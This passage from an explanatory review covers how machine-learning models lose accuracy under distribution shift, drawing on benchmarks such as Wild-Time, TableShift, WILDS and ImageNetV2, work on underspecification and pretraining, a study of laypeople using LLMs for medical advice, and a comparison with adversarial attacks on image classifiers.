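*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of six tasks in which every test case is later than the training cases. In one task, a model trained on American high-school portraits from before 1970 predicts the recorded gender of pupils in later portraits. Two other tasks use hospital admissions from 2008 to 2013 for training and later admissions for testing.

| Task | Score on the training period | Score on later years | Fall in points |
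|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school portraits (accuracy) | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital (AUC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Readmission within 15 days (accuracy) | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Topic of a news headline (accuracy) | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a scientific paper, from its title (accuracy) | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |
| Land use from satellite images (accuracy) | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |

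Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the average drop in these scores is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting values. Models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, so the number of years since training was a poor predictor of the loss.

The hospital mortality model lost 44% of its discrimination above chance, far more than the kidney-injury models in the previous section, whose AUC held steady for nine years. The difference may come from the mortality model's inputs, which are only ICD-9 codes for diagnoses and treatments. American hospitals switched to ICD-10 during the test period, so part of the loss may come from changed record-keeping. The result is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 9 points across three training runs. Hospitals usually finalise such codes after a patient has left, so the result is weak evidence of how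 a warning system would perform during the stay.

### Tables of people

Banks, hospitals and public agencies often hold their data as tables, with one row per person and columns for facts such as age or income. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such tables. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people and tested them on another. The table lists nine of the tasks and how much performance the best ordinary model lost on each.

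| What the model predicts | How the test group differs | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance cover | Disability | 14.5 |
| Low graduation rate at a college | Type of college | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
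| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region of the US | 2.6 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region of the US | 1.3 |

The median loss over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. The four tasks with the largest losses were also the four where the share of "yes" answers changed most between training and test. Across tasks and models, the size of this change correlated with the size of the loss at about 0.7.

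Some of that link is arithmetic. A model might correctly classify 90% of people who repay a loan and 60% of those who do not. If 70% of borrowers repay, its accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. If only 40% repay, its accuracy falls to 72%, even though it classifies each group as well as before. Dividing borrowers by their estimated risk almost guarantees such a change in the repayment rate. A lender expanding into another region would be unlikely to see such a large difference, and models lost little accuracy on the two regional tasks in the table.

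Gardner and colleagues compare accuracy on the test group with accuracy on the training groups, so the losses they report also include any difference in difficulty between the groups. They do not measure how well a model trained on the test group would perform on that group.

### Did the inputs change, or their meaning?

A performance gap measures the size of a loss but doesn't identify its cause. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built WhyShift, a testbed for tabular data, to examine whether a loss comes from a change in the inputs or a change in how they relate to the outcome. An example with invented numbers shows how to separate the two. A lender trains a model in one region, where most borrowers are employees, and uses it in another, where half are self-employed.

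| | Share of borrowers, old region | Share, new region | Error rate, old region | Error rate, new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 80% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | | | 14% | 26% |

The overall error rises by 12 points. To find how much of this comes from the inputs, apply the new region's mix of borrowers to the old error rates:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

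The change in who applies therefore accounts for 6 percentage points, from 14% to 20%. The other 6 come from the model now being wrong more often about the same kind of borrower, which means the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

The split depends on the order of the steps. Applying the new error rates to the old mix first gives 17.6%, and in this order the changed relation accounts for 3.6 points and the changed mix for 8.4. Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing error rates on the shared population described in the first section.

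As with the employment model in the first section, reweighting the old data can help if the mix has changed. A changed relation between inputs and outcomes requires outcomes from the new region or another input, because more old data would only reinforce the wrong rule. The missing input here might be occupation, if the self-employed are mostly shopkeepers in one region and farmers in the other.

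Koh and colleagues describe how the relation between roof type and wealth might change across countries in poverty mapping. A metal roof marks a wealthier household than a thatched one in Kenya and Uganda, but it might mark a poorer one in another country. Giving more weight to Kenyan villages with metal roofs would not correct a model's errors there. In Wild-Time's scientific papers, "neural network attack" was at first a computer security phrase and later became common in machine learning, so the same title could belong to different fields in different years.

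Gardner and colleagues also looked for the cause of the losses in TableShift. Neither changes in the inputs nor changes in their relation to the outcome were clearly linked to the size of the loss. They suggest that input changes may cause the part of the loss that the change in the outcome's frequency does not explain, because models' predictions shifted almost exactly in step with the inputs (a correlation of 0.99). This is weak evidence, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs and would shift with them whatever caused the errors. Gardner and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

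Sometimes a performance gap between groups is not caused by shift. Koh and colleagues examined records of New York police stops, in which a model predicts whether a pedestrian has a weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the White pedestrians it flagged. When the model was trained only on Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1%, so reweighting or adding more data of the same kind would probably not close the gap. They suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because the policing was biased.

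### Training methods made for shift

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error over all training cases. Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed many alternatives that use the source labels to make a model hold up at new sources. Koh and colleagues tested three:

- **CORAL** adds a penalty when the model's internal features have different averages or correlations at different sources.
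- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty when the best way of turning those features into a prediction differs between sources.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the error at whichever source currently has the highest.

| Score under shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
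| Genetic treatment of cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Animal species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Ordinary training matched or beat the alternatives on most of the ten datasets. When the researchers tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties, they usually chose the weakest setting they had tried, which suggests that the penalties hurt performance more than they helped.

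The improvement on toxic comments comes largely from reweighting the training data. Toxic comments are a minority, and giving the toxic and harmless classes equal weight in training was enough to raise the worst-group score to 69.2, almost as high as Group DRO's 70.0. CORAL and IRM used similar reweighting on this dataset, and their penalties seem to have added nothing.

Claims for a new method can depend on how its inventors tuned it and which methods they compared it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that earlier comparisons were hard to trust because the datasets, types of model and rules for choosing settings all varied. They reran nine methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best results. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule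 for choosing its settings, because a developer has no labelled cases from the place where the model will be used.

Researchers disagree about which data to use for tuning. According to Koh and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results with held-out data from the training sources, while in WILDS a separate set of new sources worked as well or better. WILDS has many more sources per dataset, and they tend to be more alike, so performance on one new source may better predict performance on another.

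Later benchmarks gave similar results. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on TableShift, allowing each 100 tuning attempts. None consistently beat standard gradient-boosted tree models, the type Epic adopted for its second sepsis model. Some methods narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar groups by lowering accuracy on the familiar ones.

On Wild-Time, several methods beat ordinary training on some tasks, but none did so consistently. One of them, EWC (elastic weight consolidation), trains on the years in order and limits changes to the parts of the model that mattered for earlier years. It scored 5 points higher than ordinary training at predicting hospital readmission and 4 points higher at classifying scientific papers, but 11 points lower at predicting hospital deaths and 10 points lower at classifying land use. A developer choosing a method before seeing the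 later data could not have known whether EWC would help or hurt.

Methods aimed at a known change have a better record. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work, on slides from the same collection as Camelyon17, in which randomly altering the stain colours during training closed the gap between hospitals. Local data can help even when the cause of the performance loss is unknown. One slide from the fifth hospital added about 12 points, while CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which had no local slides, all scored below ordinary training there. Fine-tuning on local photographs improved the skin-cancer classifiers more than each of three methods for protecting badly served groups.

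### From benchmark to product

A typical gap in these benchmarks is not an estimate of what a typical product loses. WILDS, Wild-Time and TableShift all required a dataset to show a drop in performance before they would include it. Koh and colleagues also describe several realistic shifts that they left out because the loss was small or absent:

- A model that rated Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2018 after training on earlier ones lost at most 1.1 points in any year, compared with a model trained on the later reviews. For Yelp reviews, the largest loss was 3.1 points.
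- A model that learned to recognise cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California.
- A similar model, trained on images from all times of day, did slightly better on images taken outside daylight hours (89.7%) than on the full mixture (87.1%).

These results depend on the task. Using the same driving images, other researchers found that models did worse on night-time scenes when they had to draw a box around each object. Recognising that an image contains a car is easier, since its tail lights may be enough.

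The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Wild-Time and WILDS both tested land-use classifiers on the same collection of satellite images. Wild-Time trained on images up to 2015 and reported an average fall in accuracy of 4 points. In WILDS, which trained on images from before 2013, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on average and 26 points in the worst region, or 16.3 points in the worst region against the fairer baseline.

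Benchmark models are also simpler than many products. The wildlife photographs in WILDS come from a 2020 competition. The best entrants used a separate program to find and crop the animal, then considered several photographs from the same sequence. Koh and colleagues used neither technique, so that differences in score would reflect the training method. A conservation group could use both and might lose less performance at a new camera.

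Products can also fail in ways these scores do not measure. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, so its accuracy figures do not show how many false alarms a pathologist would get when tumours are rare. The benchmarks mostly score classifications or rankings and do not test whether an alarm threshold still suits a new machine, which was the main problem in the Aberdeen and London mammography studies. WILDS also leaves out feedback loops, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives, as BEACON's alarms may have done in Bern.

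## Do more accurate and larger models lose less?

A hospital choosing between two models will usually take the one that scored higher in internal testing. That makes sense if the model is also better on new patients, but it may not be if its higher score came from overfitting the original data.

Engineers have the same worry about the systems they design. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, illustrated it in the late 1990s with a simple model of a forest. Trees stand on a grid, and a spark that hits one burns every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks usually land and arranges trees and firebreaks so that as many trees as possible survive on average. The best layouts are densely planted, with most of the firebreaks where sparks are common. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks begin to land evenly across the forest,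 large fires become more common than small ones. Fewer trees survive on average in a randomly planted forest, but neither change affects it much.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a forest has 900 trees in the west and 900 in the east, and 90% of fires start in the west. The forester can build enough firebreaks to make 12 blocks, and each fire destroys one block. One layout has nine blocks of 100 trees in the west and three blocks of 300 in the east. The other has 12 blocks of 150 trees.

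| Average trees lost per fire | 90% of fires start in the west | Fires start evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks mostly in the west | 120 | 200 |
| Firebreaks spread evenly | 150 | 150 |

Carlson and Doyle saw the same pattern in power grids, computer networks and living organisms, though they warned that their forest does not realistically represent any specific system. If the same argument holds for trained models, years of tuning on one dataset will make them more accurate on that dataset but less accurate elsewhere. The strong form of this prediction is that the model that is best on the original data should do worse than other models on new data, as the tailored forest does. The weaker form is that it should lose more accuracy than the others but may still be the most accurate.

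### A new test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. It suits a test of this prediction because researchers competed on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, had paid workers check them using the original instructions, and selected 10,000.

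| Model | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Fall in points | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

Every model did worse, but few changed places by much. A straight line summarises the results well:

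accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on the original test − 20.2

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. If researchers had only been fitting their models to the old images, the later models would have gained little on the new ones. The result is strong evidence against a reversal in the models' ranking, at least for a change this mild. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use of the test set could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

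Whether the better models also lost less depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points of accuracy or as relative growth in the error rate. Recht and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The best model's accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method's fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's slightly less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

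The choice of images seems to have caused most of the fall. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, which differed in how readily the workers had recognised the category in each photograph. All the labels were correct, but average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one, 3.2 lower for another and 2.1 higher for the third. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, which suggests that the new images were harder only for the models.

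### A line through thousands of models

ImageNetV2 could be a special case, since its makers tried to avoid any shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) therefore trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on a range of larger shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its accuracy without it, on a scale that stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a straight line explains.

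| What changes in the test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images from the original source | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region (FMoW) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Lighting and texture in computer-generated images | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models (iWildCam) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch (iWildCam) | 63 | 0.536 |

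In the experiments that varied one setting at a time, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Heavily tuned models did not drop below the line, as they would have if tuning had raised accuracy on the original data while lowering it elsewhere. A model on the line can still lose a lot of accuracy. The land-use classifiers follow the line closely, but the one in the previous section misclassified two in three African locations.

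Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why a line might appear. Suppose that each image has a difficulty and each model a skill s, and that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A harder test set has a higher μ for every model, so the more skilled model stays ahead. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation, but the formula shows what the line depends on: an image that is hard for one model has to be hard for the others too. That fails when some models rely on a clue that is valid in one place and misleading in another.

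### Robustness beyond accuracy

If accurate models do better under shift anyway, a high score on shifted data does not show that a model is unusually robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

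Here β is the line fitted to standard models. For a model with an ordinary accuracy of 80%, the ImageNetV2 line above predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new images. If the model reaches 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A second model with an ordinary accuracy of 84% reaches 73% on the new images. This is higher than the first model's 71%, but the second model's effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 73% for it.

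Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them built with methods meant to increase robustness. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2 and similar test sets, the best models trained this way scored one or two points above the accuracy predicted from their original ImageNet scores, while the typical drop on ImageNetV2 was more than ten points. More data did not always help. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one scored 1.1 points above its predicted accuracy and the other scored 0.23 points below.

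A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model less accurate on both the original and the shifted data, as adversarial training did on video frames. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that accuracy under shift rise too. The measure also depends on a linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy under shift, which some datasets do not have.

### Equal at home, unequal elsewhere

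The clearest exception is Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark with five hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the internal test ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread was still wide after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

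D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several rules fit the training data about equally well, and nothing in the training procedure favors the one that also works elsewhere. One network might learn the shape of cell nuclei and another the shade of the stain. If both rules work at the training hospitals, the networks will score about the same on the internal test. Random starting values alone can determine which rule a network learns, which would explain why Koh and colleagues' training runs differed so much at the fifth hospital.

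A model that is more accurate at its training sites can even be less accurate at a new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17, stopping after between one and ten passes through the data. For almost every network, the versions that were slightly more accurate at the training hospitals were less accurate at the new one. Because the differences in accuracy at the training hospitals were small, the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of accuracies. Across this range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell.

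Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The remaining models had nearly the same internal accuracy but very different results at the new hospital. Many benchmark studies also choose models by internal accuracy, which discards any model that is slightly less accurate at the training hospitals but performs better elsewhere.

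The same clue can help a model under a mild shift and harm it under a severe one. The following example uses invented numbers in the linear setting where Teney and colleagues prove that a trade-off can occur. Suppose the severity of a disease is y = x + e, where x is a reliable finding and e is noise with variance 1. The model can also use how urgently a doctor ordered the scan, z = y + u, which tracks severity with noise u. At the training hospital, u has variance 1.

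A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 at every hospital. The best model for the training hospital uses both inputs and predicts x + ½(z − x), which halves the error there. At a hospital where u has variance v, its error is ¼ + ¼v.

| Variance of the noise in z | Error using x only | Error using x and z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training hospital) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
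| 9 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

When the variance doubles, the model with the extra clue loses more but still performs better. The order reverses only above a variance of 3. This fits Teney and colleagues' view that the positive link holds under mild shifts and the inverse link under stronger ones, in which more of the useful clues become misleading. Both forms of Carlson and Doyle's worry can therefore be justified, depending on how much the new site differs from the old one.

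How often the order reverses in practice is unknown. Teney and colleagues report some reversal on four of five further datasets, but its strength varied. It was clear for sorting scientific papers from later years and for waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers reversed the usual link between bird and background in the test images. On toxic comments, it was pronounced when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and minimal when they trained only the last layer. On school portraits, it was slight and appeared only among the most accurate models. For hospital readmissions, the only medical task among the five, the more accurate models were mostly better in later years too.

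Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are inputs with no useful information about the answer, can also be enough to make models that are more accurate on the original data less accurate on new data. Medical data often have both. For example, the labels in public chest X-ray collections contain errors, and each image includes many details unrelated to disease.

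Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often protect a system by running it below its peak yield. A developer could similarly stop training early or accept a slightly lower internal score. But only labelled cases from other sites can show how much internal performance to give up, and on Camelyon17 a good result at the fourth hospital did not reliably predict one at the fifth. The trade-off is also not inevitable. Teney and colleagues report that methods that build knowledge of the task into training have outperformed their best models at both the training hospitals and the new one.

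### What pretraining adds

A pretrained model is first trained on broad data and then adapted to a particular task. Larger models usually come with more and broader data, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of data. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both with and without a shift. On satellite images, pretrained models fell on the same line relating the two accuracies as other models, so they were no more robust than their accuracy without a shift implied. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a model handle unfamiliar wildlife cameras but help little with satellite images, which all show the ground from above.

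CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, brought much larger gains in robustness. It learned from web images and their accompanying text, and users can apply it to a new task without further training by describing the categories in words. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of CLIP's unusual features caused these gains. Switching from ImageNet's pictures to a different collection of web photographs changed robustness substantially, while their experiments ruled out the number of training images, the use of language and the training objective as the main cause. They conclude that the choice of training data matters most and that captions help mainly because they make such data easy to assemble.

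*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as still open, though it too treats the training data as essential to any comparison. If Fang and colleagues are right, a buyer learns more from asking what data a model was trained on than from asking how large it is. Part of CLIP's advantage may also be that the test images were less new to it. For example, a model trained only on photographs has never seen a sketch, but sketches are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from.

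Fine-tuning can reduce the benefit of pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Teney and colleagues, found that pretrained models lie above the usual line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy early in fine-tuning, but gradually return to it as training continues. A hospital that fine-tunes a broad model on its own narrow data may end up with a model that relies on local clues about as much as one trained from scratch.

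Newer models that handle both images and text also show a trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two of moderate size, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, on questions where an incidental feature of the image suggests the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on many kinds of misleading feature made both models more accurate on kinds they had not seen before but less accurate on ordinary questions. This is presumably because the same features usually point to the right answer, so a model that ignores them loses useful information.

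### Pathology and patient records

Pathology offers a direct medical test, because many groups have pretrained large models on microscope slides from many hospitals. These models convert each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar numbers count as neighbours. Ideally, a breast tumour's neighbours would be other breast tumours. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) compared how strongly cancer type and medical centre influenced each image's 50 nearest neighbours, using an index where a value above 1 means that cancer type dominates. Only one of the ten models tested, Virchow2, scored above 1.

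*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, for nine of the ten models, the medical centre could be predicted from the model's numbers with 93% to 99% accuracy. This information can cause errors if the final classifier uses it, as it seems to have done here. Errors tended to arise when images of other cancers from the same centre had similar numbers, so a slide could be misdiagnosed because it resembled other slides from its own hospital. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had the same weakness in 2018, and broader pretraining has not removed it.

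*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a larger comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, apparently on a different scale from the earlier index, and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), which is the best evidence in medicine that scale helps. The amount of data may not be the reason, however, since larger collections usually also come from more hospitals and scanners. Correcting both the stain colours and the models' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

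*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten pathology foundation models to make them less sensitive to which centre a slide comes from, and tests them on slides from 34 centres. It attributes the differences between centres to surgical technique and laboratory routine as well as stains and scanners, which would explain why adjusting the colours is not enough.

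The evidence from patient records is more favourable, but there is less of it. Some models are pretrained on many patients' histories before they learn to predict a particular outcome. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) cites results in which such models needed fewer labelled cases and were more robust over time and across groups of patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* also cites a 2023 finding that they are more robust in later years. A pretrained model may have a higher AUC in later years only because it started higher, so the comparison has to allow for how well each model did before the shift, as it does with images.

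Grouping the entries in a record into clinical concepts defined by experts may achieve some of the same benefit more simply. The insurance study also cites work from 2019 in which this grouping made models more robust over time. A concept such as "heart failure" can stay the same when the coding system changes, as in the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, even if every individual code is different.

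### Language models and the people who use them

Large language models have the broadest training data, and they answer medical exam questions well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that helps ordinary people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they would normally use. Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice.

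| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or visited websites they trusted, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

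The table shows where much of the performance was lost. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the doctors' full text, but only about 69% of the time in conversation, where they had only what participants told them. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important information. Participants also failed to use many of the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

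Models that were more accurate on their own did not do better in conversation. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions on its own but mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, though the margins of error overlap and three models are too few to establish a pattern. Exam scores also predicted participants' results poorly. On questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, got better results than real people and named the right conditions in different scenarios.

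The participants were reading about an illness they did not have, so they may have described symptoms less fully or more calmly than a worried patient would. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them would do better.

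## How does this loss compare with adversarial fragility?

The losses described so far happened without anyone trying to cause them. Researchers who attack image classifiers report much larger losses, often down to an accuracy of 0%. These figures are not directly comparable with a ten-point drop at a new hospital, because the drop is an average over cases that occur, while an attack measures performance on worst cases that someone has to construct.

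### The worst change within a limit

An adversarial test measures how many images a classifier still gets right when an opponent may alter each one within a fixed limit. Write f(x) for the classifier's answer on image x, y for the correct answer and δ for the alteration:

robust accuracy = share of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ no larger than ε

An image counts as wrong if even one allowed alteration makes the classifier mislabel it. The limit ε usually applies to each colour value of each pixel separately. In an ordinary image file these values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255 of that range, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108.

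Changes this small can have a large effect because an opponent can choose them so that their effects add up. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that a classifier adds them up, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. If every value moves up or down by 8 at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by about 8 × √3,072, or 443. An opponent who knows the weights can shift it by 8 × 3,072, or 24,576, which is 55 times as much. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that researchers generally trace the weakness to the parts of a network that behave like a sum. They also note that harmful alterations are only a small fraction of all possible alterations, so a new scanner is unlikely to produce one by accident.

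The standard attack, projected gradient descent, finds a harmful alteration in small steps:

1. Calculate for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error.
2. Move every value slightly in the harmful direction.
3. Pull back any value that has passed the limit, and repeat.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can prepare the images on it directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may instead prepare them on a similar network, hoping they also fool the target.

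*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked images at the 8/255 limit. The leading network, from 2024, scores 93.68% and 73.71%. Its developers used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, and added 300 million synthetic images. An early adversarially trained network, from 2018, scored 44.04% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first.

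Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A variant of the leading network, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have ranked first, but an attack adapted to its design cut the figure to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee instead, but with much lower accuracy on unaltered images. One network on the list has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.24% but classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

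For ImageNet's larger photographs, the limit is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model's accuracy is 78.80% without an attack and 62.12% under attack. The accuracy under attack may be too high, because this is another MeanSparse model, and three such models on smaller images lost two or three percentage points to adapted attacks.

Medical classifiers are just as easy to attack. Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks on public data to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma in magnified skin images. They changed each pixel by at most 0.02, which is about 5 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and judged the altered images indistinguishable from the originals by eye. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of all three networks to 0%. When they used a separately trained network of the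 same design to create the altered images, accuracy was 0.01% for retinal photographs, 15.1% for X-rays and 37.9% for skin images.

### Both losses on one scale

To compare these results with natural shifts, one can express each loss as a share of the answers that were correct before:

share lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

The natural shifts in the table come from earlier sections. AUC has its own column because neither scale can be converted into the other.

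| Test | Accuracy before and after | Share of correct answers lost | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural shift** | | | |
| Street scenes, New York to California | 87.9%, 86.9% | 1% | – |
| ImageNetV2 (ResNet-152) | 78.3%, 67.0% | 14% | – |
| Tumour tissue at a new hospital | 82.9%, 71.0% | 14% | – |
| Hospital readmission in later years | 73.0%, 61.3% | 16% | – |
| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai, local and imported network | – | – | 0.802, 0.695 |
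| **Attack on a defended network** | | | |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8%, 62.1% | 21% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7%, 73.7% | 21% | – |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 75.2%, 42.7% | 43% | – |
| **Attack on an undefended network** | | | |
| Melanoma, black-box | 87.6%, 37.9% | 57% | 0.858, 0.071 |
| Collapsed lung, black-box | 94.9%, 15.1% | 84% | 0.937, 0.014 |
| Diabetic eye disease, black-box | 91.0%, 0.01% | 100% | 0.910, 0.002 |
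| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.8%, 0.0% | 100% | – |

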